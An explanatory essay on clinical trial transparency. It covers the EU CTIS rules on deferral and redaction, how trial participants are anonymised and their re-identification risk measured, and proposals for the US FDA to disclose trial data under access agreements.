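The companies in the court cases wanted to protect reports on medicines that the EMA had already assessed. In the trial database, CTIS, the dispute starts years earlier, when a medicine may be in its first tests on people and its developer has more to lose. When CTIS opened in January 2022, it offered sponsors two ways to protect confidential information. They could black out passages and publish the rest of the document at once, or they could ask for a deferral, which kept the whole document unpublished until the secret no longer mattered. Since June 2024, sponsors can no longer ask for a deferral.

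### Four grounds for confidentiality

Both methods depend on Article 81(4) of the Clinical Trials Regulation, in full the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014). The article makes the database public by default. Information can stay confidential only if there is a good reason to:

- protect personal data;
- protect commercially confidential information, taking particular account of whether the medicine has a marketing authorisation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure;
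- protect confidential communication between member states while they prepare their assessment of the trial;
- make sure that member states can supervise the trial effectively.

The public interest can override only the commercial ground, and the EMA expects that to happen rarely, for example in a pandemic. In 2015 it also gave very serious safety incidents as an example, such as the 2006 London trial of TGN1412, an antibody that left six healthy volunteers critically ill.

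The regulation's recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose. They aren't binding, but courts and agencies use them to interpret the law. Recital 68 says that the data in a clinical study report are in general not confidential once the company has its marketing authorisation, the procedure has otherwise ended, or the company has withdrawn its application. The company then has 30 days to file the report in CTIS. The recital also says that a trial's main characteristics and results, including the reasons for stopping it early, should in general not be confidential.

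### The first system

The original rules were ambitious. Under EMA's *Appendix, on disclosure rules* (2015), the public would eventually see nearly everything in the application for a trial except the manufacturing data, and every version of each document would stay visible. Publication would normally follow the decision on the trial, but sponsors could ask to postpone it. The EMA sorted trials into three categories to decide for how long:

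- Category 1 covers the first safety tests of a medicine, typically in around 30 people, and trials that compare a copy of a medicine with the original.
- Category 2 covers phase II and III trials, which test whether a medicine works in patients.
- Category 3 covers trials of authorised medicines in their approved or otherwise established use.

A sponsor could defer publishing the protocol for up to seven years after a category 1 trial ended and up to five years after a category 2 trial. For a category 3 trial, it could wait until the summary of results came out, usually a year after the trial ended. If the trial became part of an application for marketing authorisation, the deferral ended when the authorisation procedure ended. According to a legal note on JD Supra, sponsors had to seek approval for a deferral, and none was available for trials in a public health emergency.

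The EMA chose five years because that is roughly the midpoint of a medicine's development, which takes about ten. Category 1 trials got two more years because they start earlier and are shorter. A fixed limit was necessary because companies abandon about 80% of the products they test in people. If publication had depended on authorisation alone, the documents on most of these products would never have appeared.

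Sponsors had to submit a summary of results within 12 months of the end of a trial. In category 1 they could postpone its publication by another 18 months, for a total of 30. The EMA took the 18 months from the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which keeps a patent application unpublished for 18 months after filing. A company's own disclosures can destroy the novelty of its invention, so the delay gave the company time to file a patent application before the summary was published.

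Because protocols and results had different time limits, a trial's results could be published years before its protocol. If a phase II trial ended in December 2025, its results would be due in December 2026, but its protocol could stay hidden until December 2030. For those four years, readers could not check the results against the trial's plan or tell whether the sponsor had changed its main outcome after seeing the data.

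Eleven health organisations and four academics objected to this in an open letter to the EMA's Management Board in October 2022, and called on the EMA to publish protocols unredacted. The French drug bulletin Prescrire (2022) had initiated the letter. The EMA had adopted the deferrals in 2015, but few people outside the industry would have noticed before CTIS opened, and *Health groups sound alarm over EMA plan to hide clinical trial protocols* (TranspariMED, 2022) described them as a new plan.

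### Why the EMA dropped deferral

The EMA's own reasons were mostly practical. Its *Revised CTIS Transparency Rules* (2023) states that deferral complicated information management and data security, which caused some uncertainty in the use of CTIS. CTIS also published many documents, including optional attachments that repeated information already in the database. Sponsors had to prepare them all for publication, and often redacted documents as well as deferring them. The EMA acknowledged that heavily redacted documents were of limited use to patients or anyone else.

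The agency held a public consultation from 3 May to 28 June 2023. It asked whether there were compelling reasons to keep deferrals and whether redaction alone could protect commercial information. It received 204 responses from sponsors, contract research organisations, academics, authorities, ethics committees, health professionals and patients' groups.

The International Society of Drug Bulletins (ISDB), a network of independent publications about medicines, opposed deferral. Its *Public consultation on the transparency rules* (2023) argued that publishing protocols before recruitment starts makes researchers more accountable, and that publishing results promptly prevents sponsors from reporting only the favourable ones. ISDB accepted that sponsors could redact commercial secrets if they justified each redaction. But it claimed that clinical data can never be commercially confidential,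 which goes further than Article 81(4). If deferrals were still allowed, it wanted national authorities to examine each one in depth and allow it only in exceptional cases.

Other respondents thought deferral would be useful if sponsors still had to publish many documents, because redacting them all would be too much work. The EMA addressed this concern by cutting the number of documents to be published. A later presentation, EMA's *Revised CTIS transparency rules*, described a consensus on simpler rules and earlier access to key documents. Outsiders can't verify how broad the consensus was, because the agency told respondents that it would not publish their answers, and its summary doesn't say how many wanted to keep deferral or who they were.

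### The rules since June 2024

The Management Board adopted the revised rules on 5 October 2023, and they took effect on 18 June 2024, when a new public website launched. The EMA kept the three categories but now uses them to set fixed publication dates.

| Type of trial | Protocol under the first system | Protocol now | Summary of results now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1, adults only | At the decision on the trial, or up to 7 years after its end | 30 months after the end of the trial | 30 months after the end of the trial |
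| Category 1, involving children or part of a plan for testing the medicine in children | At the decision, or up to 7 years after the end | With the summary of results | When the sponsor submits it |
| Category 2 | At the decision, or up to 5 years after the end | At the decision | When the sponsor submits it |
| Category 3 | At the decision, or up to publication of the results | At the decision | When the sponsor submits it |

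The biggest improvement is in category 2. In the earlier example, the protocol would now appear before the phase II trial began. TranspariMED's *EMA will no longer allow pharma companies to keep clinical trial protocols secret* welcomed the change, since nobody can fully evaluate a trial's results without knowing its design.

For early trials in adults, the gain is smaller. A protocol that could have stayed secret for seven years is now published after two and a half, but one whose sponsor would not have asked for a deferral is published later than before. The law firm note *Updated transparency rules for EU clinical trials* (A&O Shearman, 2023) points out that sponsors get more legal certainty in return. The ISDB had asked for publication within 12 months of the end of every trial.

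The delay also covers more than small safety tests. Some trials that compare a biosimilar with the original medicine count as category 1 even though they enrol patients and measure how well the treatment works. The public has to wait 30 months for their results, unless the trials involve children.

### A smaller public file

The EMA says that it now publishes the documents that matter most to patients and researchers. These are mainly the protocol and its synopsis, the summaries of results, any clinical study report from a marketing application and, for category 2 and 3 trials, the information given to patients and the recruitment material. The documents it never publishes include:

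- the investigator's brochure, which summarises what is known about the medicine for the doctors running the trial;
- the product dossier, which contains data on its quality, safety and efficacy;
- the authorities' questions to the sponsor, and the answers;
- the authorities' assessment reports, including the final versions;
- inspection reports.

The 2015 rules would have eventually made most of these documents public. Without these documents, readers can see that an authority approved a trial, but not what worried its assessors or how the sponsor reassured them. The investigator's brochure is a particular loss because it brings together the laboratory, animal and human evidence on a medicine's risks, even if the medicine never reaches the market.

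Not all of these omissions seem to fit Article 81(4), either. Inspection reports may fall under the ground for supervision, and brochures often contain commercial secrets. But the ground for communication between member states covers the preparation of an assessment report, and in 2015 the EMA applied it to drafts and planned to publish the final reports. The four grounds don't include saving work for sponsors or making the website easier to read, though both are sensible aims. People can still request the missing documents under the Access to Documents Regulation, with the delays researchers have described.

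The website now shows only the latest authorised version of each document, also for readability. If a sponsor changes the main outcome during a trial, the earlier protocol is no longer shown. Readers may find the change in the protocol's list of amendments, or in the clinical study report if the company later applies for marketing authorisation. Otherwise, they can detect it only if they saved the earlier protocol.

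The EMA withheld even more from older trials. It stopped publishing any documents from applications submitted before 18 June 2024, including those already public, because some sponsors had relied on deferral instead of redaction. For technical reasons, it applied the rule to every older trial, whether or not the sponsor had used a deferral. The database entries remain, but the documents reappear only if the sponsor files certain changes to the trial. Without such a change, a protocol can stay unpublished indefinitely.

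The trade is still good for anyone who wants to check the results of phase II and III trials, because an early protocol is more useful for that than a brochure five years after the trial. But withholding final assessment reports makes it a poor trade for people who want to know how well the authorities do their job. The EMA could have ended deferral without withholding these reports, since the authorities write them and could prepare a public version.

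Publishing results on the new dates also depends on sponsors submitting them. In June 2026 Health Action International (2026) and other groups praised the revised rules but warned the EMA's Management Board about missing results. By then, CTIS contained more than 8,400 phase II to IV trials. The regulators replied in EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026). According to TranspariMED, the EMA quickly adopted two of the campaigners' proposed measures but did not address two other demands.

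### Confidentiality that fades

A dose that a company is testing for the first time may be a valuable secret. Disclosing it does much less harm once the company has filed a patent on it, and once the medicine is on sale, the dose is printed in the package leaflet. The current rules, in EMA's *Guidance document on how to approach the protection of personal data* (2026), therefore make commercial confidentiality depend on the stage of development, though they use the same two-part test as Policy 0070.

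In an application for a clinical trial, a sponsor may redact the dose if it is not yet public and could be patented, but could not be if disclosed before the company applies for the patent. The sponsor must explain this in its cover letter. The EMA does not allow this redaction in a clinical study report, which the company files only after the marketing procedure.

Sponsors prepare the public version of an early-trial protocol when they apply, but for a trial in adults the EMA publishes it only 30 months after the trial ends. They should redact only what will still be confidential then. For most other trials the EMA publishes the protocol at once, so more of it may need to be redacted. When a sponsor later updates a document, the EMA expects the new version to have fewer redactions.

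This should gradually make more of the file public, but only if the sponsor submits a new version. The EMA does not expect sponsors to remove redactions from documents already on the website. If a company redacts a dose and then finishes the trial without amending the protocol, the dose can stay blacked out long after it has become common knowledge. Deferral was better in this respect because the delay had a fixed end. Giving each redaction an expiry date, much as O'Reilly suggested in the Humira inquiry, would allow documents to be published early and still disclose the full text eventually.

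In 2025 the EMA added another kind of temporary redaction to its guidance on Policy 0070. Companies can redact interim results while a trial remains blinded, meaning that patients and usually their doctors don't know who is receiving the medicine and who is receiving a placebo or another treatment. Companies sometimes apply for marketing authorisation with interim results while the trial is still running. If these became public, patients might guess which treatment they were on, or leave the trial to get the one that seemed to work better.

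This is meant to keep the final results reliable, which also benefits researchers. But doctors may start prescribing a medicine before outsiders can examine some of the evidence behind its approval.

### Who checks the redactions

Under Policy 0070 the company proposes redactions and the EMA decides on each one, whereas in CTIS the sponsor decides. The public version it uploads should differ from the authorities' complete version only in the redactions. Member states may question how much the sponsor has removed, and the sponsor must then be able to show why each redaction is necessary. But it doesn't have to file a table of justifications, or even mark the confidential passages in the complete version, so an authority that wants to check the redactions has to compare the two versions.

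The written standards are similar, and the redacted document must still be meaningful to patients and doctors. Member states must have penalties for sponsors that fail to properly submit information for publication.

Enforcement seems to have been weak under the first system. The Citeline trade press report *Sponsors Under Fire For Excessive Data Redactions & Deferrals* described an analysis of CTIS that found full-page redactions and raised concerns about a lack of "push back" from member states. Academic sponsors were less careful than industry ones to remove commercial and personal information, so sponsors can also err by disclosing too much. A&O Shearman expected the end of deferral to lead to more redaction.

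In the first year of Policy 0070, the EMA rejected about three quarters of the commercial redactions companies proposed, which suggests how much difference a reviewer can make. In CTIS, similar redactions would stay in place unless an authority objected. The comparison is rough, because trial protocols contain newer secrets than the reports in a marketing application, and companies may propose more redactions when they expect to negotiate.

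Reviewing every document in CTIS line by line would be a huge task, because CTIS receives far more applications than Policy 0070 covers and the authorities have to decide whether each trial is safe and worthwhile before it can start. The authorities could instead review a random sample of documents and publish how many redactions they rejected. That would give sponsors some reason to be careful and show whether the present system works.

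Even a strict reviewer can judge only what the sponsor has put in the document. The EMA encourages sponsors to leave commercial secrets out of public documents where they are not needed, and PHUSE advises moving them to the investigator's brochure, which is not published. Information moved this way leaves no blacked-out passage in the public document.

Clinical study reports are the exception to sponsor-run redaction. A company that has to publish the same report under Policy 0070 and in CTIS should use the Policy 0070 redactions in both, so the EMA's decisions carry over. But Jørgensen, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Protection of personal data and commercially confidential information under the Clinical Trials Regulation*, expect that the public will usually see the report in CTIS first. In that case, the company has to settle its redactions with the EMA before the Policy 0070 version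 appears, or replace the CTIS version if the EMA later rejects some of them.

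## Anonymising trial participants

A clinical study report consists mostly of summary figures, but its narratives and some of its tables describe individual participants, identified by code number. Code numbers are not enough protection for publication, because someone who knows a participant's age, country and treatment dates may still recognise her.

EU data protection law stops applying to information about a person only when nobody could identify that person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. The EMA's 2018 guidance gives companies two ways to show that a report meets this standard. A company can show that readers cannot single out a participant, link separate records about the same participant, or infer anything about them. Or it can measure the risk that someone will identify a participant and show that it is very low. The agency expects companies to need the second method,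 because readers who want to judge a medicine's safety have to follow the same patient from the first dose to the side effect. The agency confirmed in the 2025 version of the guidance that it prefers a risk assessment.

### Direct and indirect identifiers

A direct identifier, such as a name, email address or telephone number, identifies a person on its own. An indirect identifier, such as age, sex, country or the date of a hospital visit, does so only when combined with other details.

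A detail counts as an identifier only if it stays fairly stable over time, differs between people, and is something an outsider could know. Most laboratory results don't meet these criteria. A participant's liver enzyme level on the day of her third visit may be unique, but her neighbours don't know it and she may not either.

Companies can remove nearly all direct identifiers without harming the science. The exception is the participant's code number, which links the passages about one person. A company may black it out or replace it with a new code throughout the report. A new code keeps the link, but it also lets a reader collect everything the report contains about that person, so the EMA leaves the choice to be made case by case.

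Indirect identifiers are harder to deal with because they carry scientific information. Age, weight and ethnicity can affect how well a medicine works, and medical practice varies between countries. Locations and dates add most to the risk of re-identification, since outsiders can often find them elsewhere. The EMA also wants companies to break the link between individual participants and the hospital that treated them. Otherwise, a reader could work out which hospital recruited most of a country's participants and focus their search there.

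### The six steps

The EMA recommends that a company work through the following steps:

1. Find the direct and indirect identifiers in the reports.
2. Consider who might try to identify participants, and how.
3. Decide which details readers need for scientific purposes.
4. Set a limit for the risk of re-identification and measure the actual risk.
5. Choose techniques that bring the risk within the limit, and apply them.
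6. Document the method and the reasons for it.

For the second step, the guidance describes four parties who might identify participants. An organisation might have a financial interest in identifying many of them. Journalists might look for a participant the public is interested in. Someone, possibly an academic, might want to identify any participant, to embarrass the company or turn the public against publication. And a reader might recognise an acquaintance by chance.

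The agency believes the most likely threat to a public document is a demonstration attack, in which someone tries to identify any participant at all. The attacker needs to identify only one person, so the anonymisation method has to protect even the most recognisable participant in the trial.

### How to measure the risk

The calculation starts by grouping participants who have the same indirect identifiers. The risk for each record is then

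**risk = 1 ÷ number of participants in the group**

If a trial included five Belgian women in their forties, someone who knows that a particular woman of this description took part has a one in five chance of picking her record, a risk of 0.2. For public release, the EMA advises companies to use the maximum risk, the highest risk for any record in the report.

The 2018 guidance advised a maximum of 0.09 but let companies use another figure if they justified it. The 2025 version appears to keep this threshold, because the EMA's summary of the changes mentions no new figure. The new version also requires companies to fill in a form, and the EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024) still encourages 0.09.

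*Anonymising Clinical Data for Secondary Use* (Ferreira, Harbron and colleagues, 2023), a paper mainly by drug company staff, equates the 0.09 threshold with groups of at least 11. But 1/11 is 0.0909, slightly above the threshold, so a company that applies it strictly needs groups of at least 12, which bring the risk down to 0.083 or less.

### A worked example

Suppose 54 women in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg took part in a trial, and the report gives each participant's country and age band but no other indirect identifiers.

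| Country | Age | Participants | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 40–49 | 12 | 0.083 |
| Belgium | 50–59 | 14 | 0.071 |
| Netherlands | 40–49 | 11 | 0.091 |
| Netherlands | 50–59 | 13 | 0.077 |
| Luxembourg | 40–49 | 1 | 1.000 |
| Luxembourg | 50–59 | 3 | 0.333 |

The maximum risk is 1, because the report includes only one woman in her forties from Luxembourg. Anyone who knows that she took part can find her record with certainty. The older women from Luxembourg are also well over the threshold, and the younger Dutch women are just over it. The average risk per participant is only 0.11 (six groups divided by 54 people), so a low average doesn't rule out a high risk for one person.

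The company now has to make the groups larger by giving less precise information, a technique called generalisation. It has several options.

| Change | Group sizes | Maximum risk | Within 0.09? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widen the age band to 40–59 | 26, 24, 4 | 0.250 | No |
| Combine Belgium and Luxembourg | 13, 17, 11, 13 | 0.091 | No, narrowly |
| Replace all three countries with "Benelux" | 24, 30 | 0.042 | Yes |
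| Combine Belgium and Luxembourg, and widen the age band to 40–59 | 30, 24 | 0.042 | Yes |

The two successful versions have the same maximum risk but allow different comparisons. Readers can compare younger and older women if the company uses "Benelux", or the Netherlands with its neighbours if it uses the wider age band, but they can't do both. The formula does not measure which comparison matters more for this medicine, which is why the EMA asks companies to consider usefulness before they choose a technique.

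Real reports contain more identifiers, and each one multiplies the number of possible groups. Two sexes, four age bands, three countries and five ethnic groups make 120 combinations, so a trial with 600 participants would average five people in each. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the report of a typical-sized trial can include only a few indirect identifiers and still meet the threshold.

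The result also depends on the reference population, the people an attacker has to search among. The example counts only the participants in this trial. Under the EMA's instructions, a company may instead count the patients in similar trials, or even all patients in a geographic area. The woman from Luxembourg might then be one of 20, with a risk of 0.05, and the company could leave the table unchanged. Counting more people is reasonable if an attacker doesn't know who took part. But if the woman has mentioned the trial on social media, the attacker can ignore everyone outside it, and her risk is 1 again.

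Large groups do not prevent every disclosure, either. If all 24 women in their forties had once had hepatitis, anyone who knew that a woman of that age had taken part would learn that she had had it, even without finding her record. A stricter rule, l-diversity, requires each group to contain several different values of a sensitive detail. The EMA's 2018 guidance suggests that this rule may not suit trial reports because it limits what readers can infer. For example, a researcher may want to know whether one group of patients shares a medical problem.

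### Dates and case narratives

The company replaces each participant's date of birth with the year of birth. For other dates, it usually chooses a random number of days for each participant and moves all their dates by that number. If it moves one woman's dates forward by 17 days, a first dose on 3 March becomes 20 March, and a side effect on 10 March becomes 27 March. The reader can still see that the side effect occurred a week after the first dose.

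Each participant needs a separate offset. If the company moved everybody's dates by 17 days, a reader who knew one person's real date of surgery could work out the offset and recover everyone else's dates. The company can also replace the dates with study days, such as "day 1" and "day 8".

These techniques make it possible to publish a case narrative without revealing whom it describes. Suppose that the original report contains this invented passage:

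> Participant 1042, a 46-year-old woman from Luxembourg, received her first dose on 3 March. She had broken her leg in a skiing accident the previous winter. On 10 March she went to hospital with acute hepatitis and stopped treatment. She recovered by 2 April.

The company could publish this version:

> Participant A17, a woman aged 40–49 from the Benelux region, received her first dose on 20 March. [Blacked out.] On 27 March she went to hospital with acute hepatitis and stopped treatment. She recovered by 19 April.

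The skiing accident could help a neighbour recognise her and has no obvious bearing on the medicine. A safety researcher needs to know about the hepatitis, its timing and its outcome. If the company had blacked out the whole narrative, the researcher would have had to rely on the summary tables, which can omit or misclassify events, as Maund's group found with duloxetine.

According to its 2025 questions and answers, the EMA therefore lets a company black out a whole narrative only in exceptional cases, when every identifier in it has to be removed. The company must explain why in its anonymisation report. The agency notes that publishing laboratory values, common side effects and procedures that every participant underwent usually has little effect on the risk of re-identification.

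The names of side effects should remain in narratives and tables. If a side effect is so unusual that it could identify a participant, the company should replace its name with a broader term from the standard medical dictionary instead of blacking it out.

### The published anonymisation report

Each package of reports comes with one anonymisation report. Companies originally wrote the anonymisation report under a few general headings. *Anonymisation Report Template* (Popescu, 2023), a presentation for the EMA, introduced a form with fixed fields, which the agency had developed with Health Canada.

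The company lists the identifiers in the documents and says what it did with each one. It gives the reference population, the risk of re-identification before anonymisation, the target risk and the remaining risk. It also names up to five identifiers that are especially useful to readers and explains how it preserved them. If it blacked out figures in summary tables or treated narratives differently from the rest of the text, it must explain how this affects the usefulness of the documents.

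A company can assess the risk qualitatively instead of calculating it, judging it to be high, medium or low based on such things as the size of the trial and the harm that identification could cause. The agency prefers a calculation, and a company that doesn't make one has to justify this in a section on deviations from the guidance.

EMA staff check whether the company has followed the guidance and applied its method consistently. They send comments, and the company must answer each one and revise the report where necessary. The agency makes a formal decision on commercial redactions, but it makes none to endorse the method or level of anonymisation.

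This arrangement leaves the company responsible for its participants' privacy, which makes sense because it holds the underlying data. It also means that when a report states a remaining risk of 0.07, the figure is the company's own calculation and has not been officially confirmed. Readers can see what the company chose to generalise or remove, but they cannot repeat the calculation without the original records.

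### Attempts to identify participants

A risk of 0.09 is a model's estimate, and an attacker may do better or worse. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* (Branson, Good and colleagues, 2020) describes the first practical test on a report anonymised by the EMA's quantitative method.

They chose a trial of nepafenac, an eye drop, in people with diabetes who were having cataract surgery. Privacy Analytics, a Canadian company, anonymised the report until the estimated risk of identifying a participant was no higher than 0.09. This estimate allowed for identifiers that the company's software might have missed. Another company, Good Research, then tried to identify the 500 participants in the United States, where public records are unusually detailed. Its analysts searched sources including social media, death records, hospital discharge records, voter registers and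 regulators' files.

After 145 hours of work, they had six suspected matches, two from social media and four from death records, or about one for every 24 hours. On a confidence scale from 1 (a complete guess) to 5, they rated four matches 1 and two matches 2.

Nobody confirmed or disproved any of the six matches. The drug company did not know the participants' names, and the researchers did not ask the hospitals to check. Branson and colleagues collected results from earlier tests on other kinds of data to give an idea of how often such matches are correct.

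| Data | Suspected matches checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital admissions | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| UK Labour Force Survey, using information from the web | 50 | 6 (12%) |
| UK Labour Force Survey, using commercial data | 50 | 14 (28%) |
| UK Living Costs and Food Survey | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| The same survey with more precise locations | 42 | 18 (43%) |
| Washington State hospital records, using news reports | 35 | 8 (23%) |

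Overall, 23% of these matches were correct. At that rate, one or two of the six nepafenac matches would be correct. Branson and colleagues think the true number is probably lower, because the earlier researchers may have checked only their most promising matches. The food survey results support the EMA's concern about locations.

Six suspected matches among 500 people is reassuring for most participants, but less so for those who died. The trial had five deaths, and the analysts found possible matches in death records for four people. Death is a public event with a date and often an obituary. El Emam, Dankar and colleagues had already concluded in *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* (2013) that identification was demonstrably plausible only for deaths in Canada's database of side effects. Data protection law generally doesn't cover the dead,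 but information about them can concern living relatives, for example if it reveals an inherited disease.

El Emam and colleagues also modelled attackers who check their guesses. An attacker with little motivation checks one possible match and gives up, while a determined one checks them all. The usual formula fits the less motivated attacker better. In a group of 12, a single guess has a one in twelve chance of success, but an attacker who can verify every candidate will eventually find the right one.

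The nepafenac test has other limits. The analysts used only lawful methods and had a limited budget. They tried to re-identify patients from a single report, which specialists had anonymised, and the patients had common conditions. The researchers also had an interest in a good result, because they included staff of Privacy Analytics and of Novartis, whose division Alcon had sponsored the trial.

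More importantly, most companies were not using the method that the researchers tested. Of the packages published by 2018, 61% relied on a qualitative assessment and only 10% on a quantitative one (the rest did not need anonymisation). Companies had devised their own qualitative methods, so the result for one carefully measured report is weak evidence of how well the others protected people.

A test of a single report can also miss what an attacker might learn by combining documents. *Data privacy protection in scientific publications* describes one drug company's checks on its own journal manuscripts. It reports several cases in which participants became easier to identify when reviewers combined details in a manuscript with published regulatory documents.

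Companies also have to guess what attackers will be able to do later. Ferreira and colleagues describe a 15-year-old boy who found his anonymous sperm donor father through a genealogy DNA database that did not exist when the man donated. When a new source like this appears, a company can anonymise its next report more thoroughly, but it cannot recall copies of earlier reports that people have already downloaded.

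### Rare diseases and small trials

If a company counts only the people in the trial, it can't meet the 0.09 threshold for a trial with 11 participants or fewer. Removing every age, country and date would put all the participants in a single group, but the risk would still be at least 1/11, or about 0.091. A trial with 30 participants could have at most two groups, because each group would need at least 12 people to meet the threshold.

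Small trials are also where readers most need the details. If one of ten participants develops liver failure, her age, other illnesses and other medicines may be the best available evidence on whether the new medicine caused it. In a trial with thousands of participants, a researcher could instead look for a pattern in the summary tables.

The EMA recognises the problem but has no special threshold for it. In its 2018 guidance, it asks for a thorough, preferably quantitative, risk assessment, and in the 2025 version it clarifies what counts as a small population. Henry-Eude advises companies to consider both the data and its context, including how common the disease is and how many people took part.

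The reported risk therefore depends heavily on the reference population. If ten people with a disease took part in a trial and 300 people in Europe have it, a company could report a risk of 1/10 or 1/300. The lower figure is valid only if an attacker doesn't know who was in the trial. That is less safe to assume for a rare disease, because patients and their families may know one another through clinics and support groups, and may know who joined.

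The industry sees the risk of re-identification as one of the main obstacles to sharing data from rare disease trials. PHUSE's *Rare Disease Clinical Data Sharing* (2025) reviews these obstacles. A related PHUSE poster argues against treating all rare diseases alike and describes them as a "spectrum of risk". The EMA calls a disease rare if it affects fewer than 5 in 10,000 people, while the US definition is equivalent to up to 8.6 in 10,000. Agencies that assess the value of medicines reserve the term "ultra-rare" for diseases that affect no more than 2 or 3 in 100,000 people.

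The label "rare disease" alone does not justify blacking out a narrative, because some rare diseases affect far more people than others. In the EU, with about 450 million inhabitants, a disease that affects 4 in 10,000 people has 180,000 patients, and one that affects 2 in 100,000 has 9,000. A company could reasonably publish more about participants in a large international trial for the first disease than about a dozen children with the second.

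Sharing trial data can both help and harm participants. Branson and colleagues cite research in which former trial participants supported data sharing with adequate safeguards. They also cite patients' fears that they could lose a job, insurance or a loan if they were identified. The benefit of further research and the harm of being recognised by a neighbour may both be greatest for someone with a very rare disease.

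### Whether companies remove too much

Kniola found in 2017 that companies had blacked out the narratives in most published reports, which raises the suspicion that some companies use patients' privacy as an excuse to hide unwelcome evidence. A company cannot claim a side effect as a commercial secret, but until the agency's staff objected, it could cover the same words with a blue box for personal data.

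Companies may black out text for more ordinary reasons. According to Ferreira and colleagues, this is still the most common method, and a company's choice often depends on its skills and software. The EMA expected companies to begin this way, because the first reports they had to anonymise were written without publication in mind. Blacking out every date is also simpler than calculating a new one for each participant and changing it consistently over thousands of pages.

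A company's incentives also encourage it to remove too much, even if it is honest. If somebody identifies a participant, the company may face legal claims and bad publicity, but if a researcher abandons a study because the narratives are missing, the company loses nothing. To find out whether some companies also hide evidence deliberately, a reviewer with the complete reports could check whether narratives that reflect badly on the medicine have had more text removed than the others.

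The guidance has done too little to correct this tendency. As Ferran and Nevitt observed, it distinguishes levels of anonymisation by the risk to participants, not by how useful the report remains. The current form requires companies to discuss usefulness but sets no minimum. A company can show that it meets the 0.09 risk limit by blacking out nearly every indirect identifier. Only the rules on narratives, side effects and summary tables give the agency firm grounds to object.

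## Publishing to everyone or giving access under an agreement

The more detail a document contains about each participant, the more a company has to remove before publishing it. Individual patient data, the separate records behind a trial report, contain the most detail. The company can instead leave the detail in and restrict who sees it. Readers then sign a data use agreement, a contract that sets out what they may do with the data and forbids anything else, such as trying to identify participants.

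In 2013 the drug companies' trade associations proposed something similar, with the companies deciding who qualified. But some people who want far more disclosure than the companies do also support agreements. The legal scholars Morten and Kapczynski make the most detailed case for agreements in *The Big Data Regulator, Rebooted* (2021), which is about the US regulator, the FDA.

### What the FDA keeps to itself

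The FDA receives more than the EMA usually does. For the most important trials, companies give it the complete datasets as well as the reports, so its staff can check the results themselves. When it approves a drug, it publishes its own scientific assessments, but in 2020 it still did not routinely release clinical study reports or patient records. *Transparency of Regulatory Data* (Egilman, Kapczynski and colleagues, 2021) reports that the FDA started a pilot in January 2018 to publish the reports of the main trials of nine new drugs, and ended it in March 2020 after publishing one.

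Anyone who wants more has to file a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The FDA had a backlog of over 3,000 requests at the end of 2018, and it can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In December 2016 the journalist Charles Seife requested the trial reports, protocols and regulatory correspondence from two trials of eteplirsen. Like PTC's Translarna, eteplirsen is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. By Seife's account, the FDA had overruled its own scientific advisers to approve it. He sued in May 2017 with free help from Yale programmes to which both Morten and Kapczynski belong, and most of the material was still secret in the summer of 2020.

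US law on confidentiality has also become more favourable to companies. Until 2019 a company generally had to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. That year, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, the Supreme Court held that information can be confidential if its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A company can pass that test without describing any harm, whereas the EU's Court of Justice requires it to explain the harm for each passage. The US ruling applies at least to requests filed before Congress amended the Freedom of Information Act in 2016.

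### Whether the FDA may publish

The FDA has sometimes said that federal law forbids it from releasing trial data. Morten and Kapczynski argue that the agency could release the data without new legislation.

Morten and Kapczynski start from the principle that an agency may release what it holds unless a law prohibits it. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't prohibit release, because its exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but don't require it to. Two other statutes might prohibit it. One is a section of the drug legislation that protects trade secrets about "any method or process". Morten and Kapczynski read this as covering manufacturing, and say no court has applied it to evidence of safety or efficacy.

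The other is the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose certain business information in a way "not authorized by law". Morten and Kapczynski think that trial data would rarely count as a trade secret. Even if some did, they argue, the FDA could issue a regulation authorising disclosure. Congress must have given the agency the power to make such a regulation, and the Supreme Court held in 1979 that the general housekeeping statute for agencies does not give it. Morten and Kapczynski therefore rely on the FDA's power to make rules for enforcing the drug legislation, and on a 2007 act that requires the government to improve the transparency of drug information.

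A company would probably challenge this step in court. The 2007 act concerns a website that communicates safety information to patients and health professionals, which is very different from a dataset of patient records. Morten and Kapczynski themselves suggest that Congress could remove the uncertainty by ordering disclosure.

Companies also invoke the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. The scholars' reply is stronger here, at least for future applications. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that an agency's disclosure of a company's data can be a taking only if the agency had first promised secrecy. If the FDA announces that it will publish data, companies that apply afterwards have no such promise to rely on. The companies' argument is harder to answer for data the FDA already holds, because the FDA states in its current rules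 that it will not disclose confidential commercial information. Morten and Kapczynski still expect the agency to win most of these cases, because of the public interest in the data and because agreements would stop competitors from exploiting the data.

### Two levels of access

They want the FDA to publish trial reports to everyone, with minimal redactions, along with its own assessments. They would require agreements only for material that could identify patients or that a competitor could misuse, mainly individual patient data.

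The system would work like this:

1. The company submits a redacted version of its data with its application, as companies do in the EU and Canada. The FDA can reject the version if the company has removed too much or too little.
2. The FDA publishes the less sensitive part on the day of approval or soon after, when insurers and medical associations are deciding what to do about the new drug.
3. A researcher who wants the rest explains who she is and what she plans to do. The FDA checks that she is credible and has a legitimate purpose, and it handles non-commercial requests first.
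4. She signs an agreement not to pass the data on, use them commercially or try to identify anyone.

For drugs already on the market, the FDA would begin with ten to twenty important ones a year.

The patient records are worth this trouble because they can contradict the summaries. Researchers who obtained the records from 33 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone found serious discrepancies with the earlier summary data, including a significantly higher risk of heart attack.

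The ban on commercial use is meant to protect data exclusivity. A generic maker with the full dataset might get around that exclusivity by presenting the trials as its own and applying for approval of an original drug. An agreement would forbid this, and the FDA would be well placed to notice a breach because the company would have to submit the data to the agency that had supplied them. The FDA would not have this advantage if the company applied in another country, but Morten and Kapczynski consider that danger exaggerated.

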